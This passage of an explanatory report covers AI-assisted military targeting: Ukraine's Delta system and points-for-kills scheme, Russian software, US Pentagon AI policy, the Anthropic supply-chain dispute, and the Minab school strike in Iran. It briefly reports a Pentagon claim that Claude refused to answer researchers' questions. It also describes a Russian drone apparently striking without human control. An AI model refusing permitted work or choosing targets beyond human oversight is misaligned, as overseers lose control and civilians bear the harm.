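A Ukrainian officer usually sees the video from which the program made its detection, so he can judge whether the framed object is a howitzer or a heap of branches. The attack drone's crew then sees the object through its own camera. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that Delta also attaches an image and the source to every object on the map, and that a user can contact the person who reported it. An Israeli analyst who knew no Arabic could not check a score built from phone calls this way.

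These checks are available but may not be compulsory. Ukraine has not published rules on how sure a crew must be before it strikes, or on whether it may act on a marker that another unit placed an hour earlier, so much depends on each unit's habits.

Small units also have more say over their tools than soldiers in most armies do. A Territorial Defence battalion wrote Vezha, the program that most operators use to watch drone streams, and the ministry later improved it and built it into Delta. Delta's developers released more than 30 updates in 2022 alone. As in the XVIII Airborne Corps, soldiers who found a fault had a fair chance of getting it fixed. Ministry ownership has since slowed hiring and added regulation, though CSIS thinks development is still faster than it was under the volunteers.

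Crews have reason to doubt a detection because drones are scarce. A unit that wastes a drone on a decoy or a burnt-out tank has one fewer for the next real target, and units at the front use up drones very quickly. An Israeli intelligence analyst who passed on a bad name did not face a similar loss. But crews have less reason to hold back as drones become plentiful, and the three drones sent after one running soldier suggest that their restraint has already weakened.

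The kind of target probably matters most. In the strip between the armies, nearly everything that moves is military, so a detector can misclassify many objects without putting a civilian at risk. The risk to civilians grows as the strip widens. By May 2026 it was 18 to 24 miles across in places, and a zone that wide includes villages where some people still live. United Nations monitors have recorded civilians killed by short-range drones on both sides of the front, most of them in Ukrainian-held territory.

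Foreign support may also restrain Ukraine, which depends on weapons, money and satellite links from governments that care how it fights. When the United States supplied cluster munitions in 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them into populated urban areas. The wish to keep donors may also affect how crews use AI detections, but this is only a reasonable guess, because no comparable promise about targeting software is public.

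### Points for confirmed hits

Since 2024 Ukraine has also rewarded units for what they hit. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a unit uploads video of a strike to Delta and receives points if reviewers confirm the result. The unit can spend the points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the shop's first year, according to ministry figures cited in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026).

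Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one example, the first came from the attacking drone and the second from a surveillance drone that filmed the body. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that analysts in a Kyiv office review thousands of hits a day and decide whether the target was hit or destroyed.

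The full list of values is classified, but officials and soldiers have disclosed some. In the table, the value for a wounded soldier comes from a Times report summarised in NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, and the values for a drone operator and a capture come from the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, then 6, and 12 since autumn 2025 |
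| Soldier wounded | 8 |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged / destroyed | 20 / 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times the points for a propeller-driven one, since December 2026 |

The ministry changes these point values to influence what units target. When killing a soldier earned 2 points, a tank, at 40, was worth as much as 20 soldiers. Killing a soldier now earns 12 points, so a tank is worth little more than three soldiers, if its value is still 40. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, said that raising the reward for infantry from 2 points to 6 doubled the number killed within a month, according to Euromaidan Press, citing Politico.

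The points may well have had an effect, but his comparison can't show how large it was. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency behind the shop, told The Washington Post that officials raised the reward because Russia was pulling its vehicles back and sending small groups of infantry forward. If so, drones would have hit more infantry even without the higher reward. Units outside the scheme could have served as a comparison, but Fedorov said 90 to 95% of fighting units took part.

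Political leaders want Russian losses to rise. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 a month the "optimal level" and gave the ministry the task of guaranteeing it. Officials counted some 35,200 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in April.

Unlike the Israeli directorate that judged its staff by how many targets they generated, Ukraine awards points mainly for confirmed results. A crew earns nothing for chasing a false detection that it can't film as a hit. Reconnaissance is an exception. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, units can earn points for reporting targets more than 20 kilometres beyond the front line, and they get extra points if somebody then hits the target. The bonus still favours reports of targets that turn out to be real.

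The scheme also rewards crews for using AI. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* reports incentives for drones whose software recommends a target and steers the last part of the flight. A crew might choose such a drone for the points, even if it doesn't trust the software's recommendations.

### Complaints about the scheme and the replies

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from soldiers. One, whom the BBC calls Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled. Delta stores the history of attacks on each target so that crews don't waste drones on wrecks. If Dymytro is right, crews sometimes ignore that information to earn points.

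Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, predicts this behaviour from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Crews may prefer targets that score well to those that matter for the battle, and the army may undervalue repair, supply and the holding of exposed positions because they are harder to count. He gives no measurements to support this argument. The ministry could test part of it by using the videos it holds to count how often units claim the same vehicle.

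*UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’* reports that Sir Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, raised a moral objection after watching a Ukrainian unit at work, saying the scheme's treatment of killing made him uncomfortable.

In reply, Joe Murphy of the University of Edinburgh argued in a 2026 article that the scheme is best understood as an innovation in procurement and logistics. He thinks critics borrow their objections from America's drone campaigns, which bear little resemblance to a war of attrition in which units urgently need equipment. He accepts that the scheme raises real moral, psychological and legal questions. Several soldiers also see practical benefits. One told the BBC that the points help replace what his unit loses, and another that they give worn-out men some motivation, though a third said that points won't stop people deserting.

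Murphy's description fits how the scheme works, but supplying equipment through points still gives crews reasons to choose one target over another. Some of those reasons are humane. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners, and rescuing wounded comrades by ground robot also scores well. More troublingly, a crew earns 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing him, which gives it a reason to strike a wounded man again. The law forbids attacking a soldier whose wounds have left him defenceless. None of these reports describes a crew doing this for the points.

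The reviewers could notice such a case, but their published task is to confirm hits. The Washington Post describes one video in which a soldier threw his hands above his head and ran before the drone reached him. The reporters took this for panic. A legal reviewer would have wanted to know whether he was trying to surrender, but no public account of the scheme mentions that question.

### What operators trust, and what nobody has measured

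Illia Malko, a Ukrainian drone intelligence operator, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it is "practically impossible to wage war today" without systems like Delta. He was talking about live video and a shared map, and he can see every day that they are useful. His remark doesn't show that he would accept an AI detection without looking at the image.

People who build the AI can be more reserved. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. At his company, an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians. He thinks automation works well against large offensives, where vehicles are in the open, and his company wants to reduce the operator's role over time.

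His estimate concerns his own field, not Delta, but it casts some doubt on CSIS's description of Avengers as able to spot objects under camouflage or in forests and to tell decoys from real equipment. The ministry's published figure of 70%, like Maven's 60%, does not separate missed vehicles from false detections, so it can't resolve the question. If the program misses many hidden guns, somebody has to keep watching the parts of the video it hasn't marked. If many of its detections are false, crews may waste drones or stop paying attention.

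The rate of false alarms matters especially at Delta's scale. If the software drew just one wrong frame per video stream per day, it would produce 75,000 false alarms a day, more than eleven for every confirmed hit in June 2026. Ukraine has not published the real rate.

No independent test of the AI's accuracy appears to be public. The ministry cites an independent assessment of Delta done after Avengers was added, but it covered cybersecurity. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian technology charity, told CEPA that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire", but she gave no figures.

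The video archive could supply some of the missing evidence. Zelensky has said that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that the military recorded each strike, according to the Ukrainian president's website. But units submit videos to claim points, so the archive favours successes, and a crew that has hit a civilian vehicle has good reason not to upload the video. Researchers would also need records of failed missions and of which strikes began with an AI detection.

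### Russia's shift towards front-line software

Russia set out to build a far more centralised system. Its doctrine describes a single automated network connecting sensors, headquarters and weapons from the General Staff to the front. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, work began in the early 2000s with technical standards, but a tactical system that went into production by 2018 had unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming. State research institutes still gathered requirements largely on paper questionnaires.

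The war has pushed Russia towards Ukraine's approach. Russian civilian engineers and volunteers wrote programs for particular tasks, including Glaz/Groza, which turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. In August 2025 Russia's defence ministry announced Svod, a new map and data system for front-line units. Ukraine has meanwhile moved somewhat towards central control by making Delta compulsory and letting a ministry set the reward for hitting each target, though its crews still choose what to attack and what to buy.

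Russian military writers, like Ukrainian officials, assign AI a supporting role and leave decisions to commanders. How Russian operators behave is much harder to establish, because CSIS's sources (official journals, public statements and more than 150 Telegram channels) contain more about the software than about whether drone crews feel free to reject its detections. Since 2025 the Russian military has also collected performance data on individual drone pilots. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, suspects that Russia may be preparing its own points scheme.

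A drone called V2U may already show the limits of Russia's stated policy. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI for recognition and decisions, but no components through which an operator could control the drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. If so, nobody can check the drone's choice of target once it has taken off.

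## United States policy on AI and civilian harm in 2025 and 2026

American political leaders have influenced targeting through staffing, budgets and contracts, whereas Ukraine's defence ministry does so by changing the points its crews earn for a hit. In 2025 and 2026, American leaders cut the offices that look for civilians and investigate strikes, replaced senior military lawyers, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and banned a supplier that wanted limits on the use of its model. Several of these decisions changed who besides the officer looks at a suggested target, but none set how long the officer must look at it.

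### Fewer people to look for civilians

After criticism of civilian deaths in American strikes, the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm in 2022. The plan called for specialists who would help commanders learn where civilians lived and worked, investigate deaths after a strike and teach other units the lessons. Some worked in the commands that run operations, and others at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires. They neither produced targets nor struck them, so they had little reason to hope that a suggested target was right.

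Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025. By the end of that year, the centre had shrunk from 40 people to nine, and the equivalent team at Central Command from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. That article summarises an Intercept investigation, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), which also found that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database.

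In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, but the law stayed in force. A year later the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other work and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) quotes his warning that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm. Al Jazeera, covering the same report, adds that the department had fully met none of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline at the end of 2025 and had left 133 actions unfinished.

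Wes Bryant, who ran harm assessments at the centre before he lost his post, called the inspector general's report a whitewash and said about 90% of the jobs were gone. He has reason to judge harshly, but the published counts come close to his estimate, with losses of 78% at the centre and 90% at Central Command.

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Others doubt that the programme suits a large war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful in a war with an opponent like China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. He may be right about China,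 but his argument doesn't explain why Central Command had one specialist instead of ten in a year when it was bombing Yemen.

The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting people who died in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). That total can't show the effect of the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, because it also depends on the number of strikes and how thoroughly deaths were investigated. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and the Pentagon may now restore part of it (Rose and Allam, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). In September 2026, however, the Pentagon sent no delegation to an allied meeting on protecting civilians, an effort that the United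 States had co-founded (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

Software has taken over some of the work. Service members now use the Maven Smart System and AskSage, another AI tool, to assess where civilians are, and the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to help the remaining staff work faster. These tools could help, since nine people can't map a whole country's schools and clinics. But if the same platform holds a suggested target and describes the civilians around it, an outdated record may appear in both. A specialist could catch the mistake by checking a source outside the platform, such as an aid agency's recent list of schools.

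### Military lawyers and "stupid rules of engagement"

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and asked for nominations for their posts and the equivalent Navy post. He said he wanted lawyers who would not act as roadblocks. These officers supervise their services' legal corps and do not approve strikes, so their dismissal did not remove a step from the targeting cycle.

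The dismissals may have changed the legal advice on strikes. Military lawyers know that the secretary removed the heads of their profession and why, and they may be slower to object to a doubtful target. The sceptics in Israel's Unit 8200 faced a similar incentive. The effect on American lawyers is plausible but unproven, because nobody has published evidence on how often they objected before and after the dismissals. In September 2025 the Pentagon also authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. The number who had been advising on operations is not public.

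Hegseth has promised to ignore "stupid rules of engagement" and has dismissed what he calls "tepid legality", but these statements are not orders. The rules for each campaign are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether he raised a civilian casualty limit in Iran or let more junior officers approve strikes there. One such delegation did become public early in 2025, when he gave commanders more freedom to approve air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones, much as Trump had done in Somalia in 2017.

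Speeches may still influence conduct. A commander who hears the secretary mock legal caution has a reason to interpret the doctrine's phrase "appropriate" judgement loosely, and a naturally cautious commander may expect no credit for being careful.

### The AI strategy and Maven's permanent place

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force. It directs the department to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. A new board can waive internal requirements that slow adoption, unless a law imposes them. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not quite do what their users intend. Neither the deadlines nor the board adds a check for the person who receives a model's output.

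On the orders of Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a programme of record in March 2026, which gives it a lasting place in the department's budget and plans. As Brian Hudson explains in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the designation should secure Maven's funding and spread its use across the military, where more than 20,000 people already used it in May 2025. The change did not affect who approves a strike, but it makes Maven harder to drop, because units will write their procedures and train their recruits around it. The new status might also bring more scrutiny, since established programmes usually have to meet written requirements and pass formal tests, but the Pentagon has published no accuracy results for Maven since the change.

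### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, soon resisted the demand for "any lawful use". Claude let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, one of four such contracts signed in July 2025, and said it had been the first to put the most advanced kind of model on classified government networks.

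The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic asked for two exceptions. Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also did not want the government to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

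On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label, usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. The department had six months to phase out Anthropic's model, Claude, and kept using it in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

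Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is what the Pentagon's suppliers do. This ban is much wider than the two exceptions Anthropic said it had asked for. The public record does not show whether the company's standard terms went further than its final offer or Michael was describing them loosely.

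The Pentagon also argued that a model with limits built in by its maker might fail when soldiers needed it. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms, and that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. Anthropic, by contrast, feared that the model would be unreliable without human supervision.

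The courts reached opposite results on the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), finding that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but barred it from telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

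On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive. The majority held that the second law doesn't require one, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes some weak points in the government's case, including that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority thought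 it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). No later ruling appears to be public, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain for now. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using the model for "war activities".

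The Pentagon has several replacements for Claude. By 1 May it had agreed terms for classified systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies, and Newsmax reported that OpenAI was also a candidate for Claude's role in Maven. xAI's model, Grok, was already in use there. In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore in a court filing that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The filing was part of a lawsuit against xAI, in which the government may have had an interest in stressing Grok's importance. Contributing to a workflow could mean ranking targets or only tidying reports.

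### Whether a supplier's terms reach the analyst

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have applied to an officer approving a target that Claude suggested. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven, using Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Even if an officer had approved each one after a few seconds, a person would still have made the decision, so the strike would not have been fully autonomous. Another essay in Just Security argues that the dispute drew attention to autonomous weapons while tools that could help forces obey the law or protect civilians remained underfunded.

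A company could write terms that govern how analysts work, for example by requiring a second source for every suggested target or a record of how long each review took. But it would struggle to check compliance, because the work happens on classified networks, and it would have little power to stop a user who broke the terms. The Decoder reports that commanders had come to depend on the system so heavily that the government would have used its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic's chief executive had ordered them to stop using it.

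The Pentagon's objection is also strongest against terms of this kind. How officers should check a target is a question of doctrine, and there are good reasons for an elected government to decide it, since voters can't remove a software company. Anthropic has a stronger case when it makes claims about the reliability of its own model, which it has tested more than anyone else has.

A model's design probably affects users more than the contract does, because the design determines whether the analyst sees the image behind a suggestion or only a fluent paragraph and coordinates.

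Replacing the model also affects trust. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps learned over several years when Maven's algorithms failed. That experience still applies to the parts of Maven that detect objects in images, but a new language model will make different mistakes from Claude's, even though the screen may look the same. Under the strategy's 30-day deadline, the model could change several times a year. Users would have to rely on what the developer or headquarters told them about each new model, like the West Point cadets who followed an adviser more often because its label said "extensively tested".

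### The administration's defence and the law's silence

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026. "AI is not making lethal decisions." His defence addresses only the final decision, and Lyngaas reported that the law sets no explicit limit on AI in the steps before it. Gary Corn, the former adviser to the Joint Chiefs, said the Pentagon's approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors" and called this the core of the fight with Anthropic. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, expects a growing need for legal experts at every stage from buying a weapon to firing it.

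The law leaves these steps open, so Pentagon policy governs them, and officials can change that policy quickly. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, "absolutely needs updating", citing new threats and lessons from Iran. He expects the policy to change more often.

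### What Congress has proposed and enacted

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can draw attention to problems but does not write laws, held a hearing on AI in targeting. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions shaped by AI, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A week later Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials, worried that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations, according to Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

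The proposals with the best chance of becoming law are in the annual defence bill for 2027. Senators also introduced several separate bills in May and June. The table lists the provisions that would matter most to somebody checking an AI recommendation. It draws on Just Security's comparison and the House wording in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Proposal | What it would change for the user |
|---|---|
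| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Commanders must be able to supervise and stop the use of force; staff train to question and override AI outputs; the Pentagon keeps a record of failures |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons extends to AI that recommends targets or weapons |
| Gillibrand bill | Uncertain or anomalous outputs go to a person for extra review |
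| Schiff bill | Tests include a realistic civilian presence; operators check outputs against the law |
| Kelly and Cotton bill | The Pentagon studies whether AI erodes its staff's skills |

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's rule would have the most direct effect on how much weight an output gets, because it ties the amount of checking to the system's uncertainty. It would work only if the system's uncertainty scores were accurate, since a mistake to which the system assigned high confidence would get no extra review. None of the bills sets a minimum time per target, requires evidence from outside the system, limits how many recommendations one person may handle in a shift, or requires a civilian-harm assessment specific to AI.

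Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave harm would suspend the system in comparable missions, start an independent review and require the Pentagon to explain the system's role publicly. Automatic suspension would be disruptive in the middle of a campaign, and it would achieve little if the fault were in an old database that all the other tools used too. The independent review seems more useful because it could find such a fault.

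Critics say the Senate bills are loosely worded. One told Responsible Statecraft that requiring "appropriate" human judgement without defining it was a loophole. The Senate committee text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

None of these proposals is law yet. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest at the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The Institute for Law & AI says the previous year's act included a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses and guidelines for buying new ones. These could help a headquarters judge a model's reliability,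 but they don't govern how an analyst checks its output.

Passing a law may not be enough either. The administration has responded to some recent defence legislation by denying that Congress can limit its power in this way, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The civilian-protection centre lost most of its staff while the law still required it to exist.

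Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind much of section 1647, to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, who told Driscoll in May that the Army was "in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee. The new chairs will be able to call witnesses and demand documents, including the inquiry into the school that an American missile hit in the Iranian town of Minab.

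## The air campaign against Iran and the strike on the Minab school

An American missile hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was part of Operation Epic Fury, the American side of a joint air campaign with Israel. The operation is by far the largest in which the United States has acknowledged using AI to help find targets. Within days critics blamed AI for the strike. Former officials then told reporters that people were at fault. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and what officials have disclosed about it supports parts of both accounts.

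### What Maven did in the campaign

The Maven Smart System first suggested and ranked targets during the planning, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, for which reporters spoke to more than a dozen people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports an account of the next steps by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who spoke on 12 March at a conference held by Palantir, Maven's developer. He said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, picked the unit best placed to strike, and proposed a route of attack and munitions. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. After a strike, Maven could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

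Accounts of the language model inside Maven differ. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare writes that commanders could ask the combined system for lists of sites such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Military Times adds that Claude drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, a military lawyer may have read a draft that took its facts from the same record as the target, but the other accounts don't mention these drafts. The later court filing credited xAI's Grok with a part in the strikes, which makes it even harder to tell which model did what.

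*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, states that staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and judge how well they served the operation's aims, but that Maven had condensed much of this work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. Maven therefore saved time mainly in the middle of the targeting cycle, after intelligence gathering and before the final reviews.

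People still approved the strikes. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that a three-star commander usually gives approval, and that sensitive targets go to someone more senior. Nobody has said publicly who approved the target in Minab.

Officials mostly praised Maven's speed. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and Stanley called the system revolutionary. The White House claimed every target was a legitimate military one, although journalists documented the destruction of civilian buildings. No official has said how many of Maven's suggestions people rejected.

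### A target every 86 seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command had hit 5,500 by 11 March, and on 8 April the White House gave a total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. The averages in the table are calculated from these totals.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Average gap between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | 86 seconds |
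| 28 February to 11 March | 5,500 | About 460 | About 3 minutes |
| 12 March to 6 April | About 7,500 | About 290 | About 5 minutes |
| All 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 340 | About 4 minutes |

After the first day, the pace settled at roughly 300 to 400 targets a day. Israel, which counted its campaign separately, had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March.

The gap of 86 seconds does not measure how long an officer had to review each target, because many people review targets at once and they had done much of the work before the war. The United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would have checked fixed targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks before the war, and those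 may have had far less attention.

Analysts could probably have checked every first-day target carefully. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in a day. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their target lists. But when targets are prepared early, even a thorough folder becomes misleading if the building changes use and nobody looks again.

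### A school on an old naval base

More than 30 Iranian schools for children of families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions are named Shajareh Tayyebeh ("good tree"). The Minab school, one of them, also took local children, many from the Baluch minority. Its building once belonged to the Guard's naval base next door, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

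Satellite images show that the school was separated from the base. Amnesty International found that a wall dividing them appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible from 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

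American records still described the site as a Guard facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of potential targets and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the database used for targeting. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

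Reports conflict on what those people were looking at. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch that were visible in 2018. Perhaps the official image was poorer than the commercial ones. Or perhaps it showed the walls and the pitch, but nobody was looking for signs of a school, because a walled yard next to a base is unremarkable to someone who already believes it belongs to the base.

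The site's supposed function is also unclear. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another said there was an arms depot target in the same area.

### The morning of the strike

It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached the school at about 9:40, and the staff began calling parents to come and collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced the closure of schools nationwide.

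The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, but Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who lost two sons, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Bloomberg's sources count two Tomahawks on the building and its grounds, while Karyanipak heard three or four explosions. An Associated Press analysis of satellite images shows damage to at least five buildings in the compound, which suggests that planners were targeting the whole site.

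A Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that the US Navy fires at coordinates. No pilot was above Minab to see parents at the school gate, so the last check before the strike depended entirely on information people had reviewed beforehand.

The estimate of civilian harm could not have protected the children either, because it assumes the target was identified correctly. If the target folder listed the school as a Guard building, planners would have counted everyone inside as part of the objective.

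Counts of the dead differ. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies by evening. Iranian state media soon gave a toll of 168. The Washington Post cites at least 175 from the same media, while CNN cites 168 children and 14 adults. The number 168 is unlikely to be both the total and the number of children, so someone probably repeated it wrongly. The firmest count comes from the research group Airwars, which identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and independently reached nearly the same figures, at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

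The Minab school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, and Airwars has since checked the victims' names. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist who distrusted the early tolls because they came only from the regime, and who wondered what 65 boys were doing in a girls' school. Her caution was reasonable in March.

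### Statements and investigations

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the government at first publicly denied striking the area. On 8 March Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the matter was under investigation and that American forces never target civilians. The next day President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the Tomahawk itself, although Iran has none. On 10 March Hegseth accused Iran of launching missiles from schools, but his office offered no evidence when reporters asked.

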